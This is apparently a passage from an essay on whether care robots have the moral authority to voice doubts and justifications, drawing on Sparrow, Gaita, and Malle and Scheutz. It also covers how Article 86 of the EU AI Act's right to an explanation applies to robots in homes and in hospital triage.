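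Sparrow draws on the philosopher Raimond Gaita to explain the difference. A sum has the same answer whoever does it, but someone facing a moral dilemma has to decide for themselves and can't hand responsibility for the choice to anyone else. The value of moral advice also depends on who gives it. We listen to people whose lives show that they understand what is at stake, and who "stand behind" their words. A sentence that is profound when such a person says it can be banal when printed on a tea towel. Sparrow argues that a machine has no such life and can't feel remorse, so it can be neither wise nor foolish.

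This objection barely applies when a robot states the cause of its doubt. A robot needs no moral authority to tell a man "I do not know whether you are her husband", because he can check the statement and respond. The same is true of many considerations, such as what the patient said about her medicines and when she said it. Sparrow himself notes that much of the advice people seek in a dilemma is about facts, and he accepts that a machine can advise people as a book does and may help them frame a decision.

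Justifications are more vulnerable, because when the robot says "Your mother has the right to decide who hears about her health", the daughter has no reason to defer to it as she might to an experienced nurse. But the robot's reason can still inform her, since she can consider for herself whether it is true. People often learn this way from arguments in books whose authors they know nothing about.

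Malle and Scheutz report in *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* that about 30% of participants in earlier studies dismissed the idea of an artificial moral agent outright, while most judged robots and humans by the same criteria. This suggests that many listeners won't discount a robot's moral language as Sparrow thinks they should. It doesn't refute him, since people may be wrong to treat machines that way. A robot can reduce the risk that listeners take its moral language too seriously by naming the person or rule behind its reason, such as "Your mother asked me to keep this private."

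Sparrow's argument can even support disclosure. If a moral decision always belongs to a person, a robot that hides its doubt and decides alone keeps that person from making it. But he adds that his conclusions also bear on whether machines can recognise a moral dilemma well enough to call for help. Where the stakes are high and people can't anticipate the problems, he thinks they may have strong reason not to use AI at all.

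### Article 86 of the EU AI Act

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions that deployers base on the output of a high-risk AI system. The decision must have legal effects on a person or affect her in a similarly significant way, and she must consider that it harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

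The right in Article 86 covers only the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as recruitment, except critical infrastructure. A care robot that counts as high-risk because it is a medical device falls under the Act's rules for regulated products instead, so Article 86 wouldn't cover it on that basis. The right is also hard to apply to a robot that acts alone, because it refers to decisions that a deployer takes. In a patient's own home, there may be no deployer for her visitors to ask.

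Article 86 applies more clearly to a hospital robot that sorts emergency patients by urgency, because Annex III lists emergency triage. If staff made a patient wait because of the robot's assessment and she believed this had harmed her health, she could ask the hospital to explain. The hospital might have to mention the robot's doubt if it was a main element of the decision, for example if staff had put her lower in the queue because the robot was unsure how to rank her. But the hospital would have to explain only after the decision, and only if she asked. Article 86 doesn't require a robot to explain its doubt before it acts.
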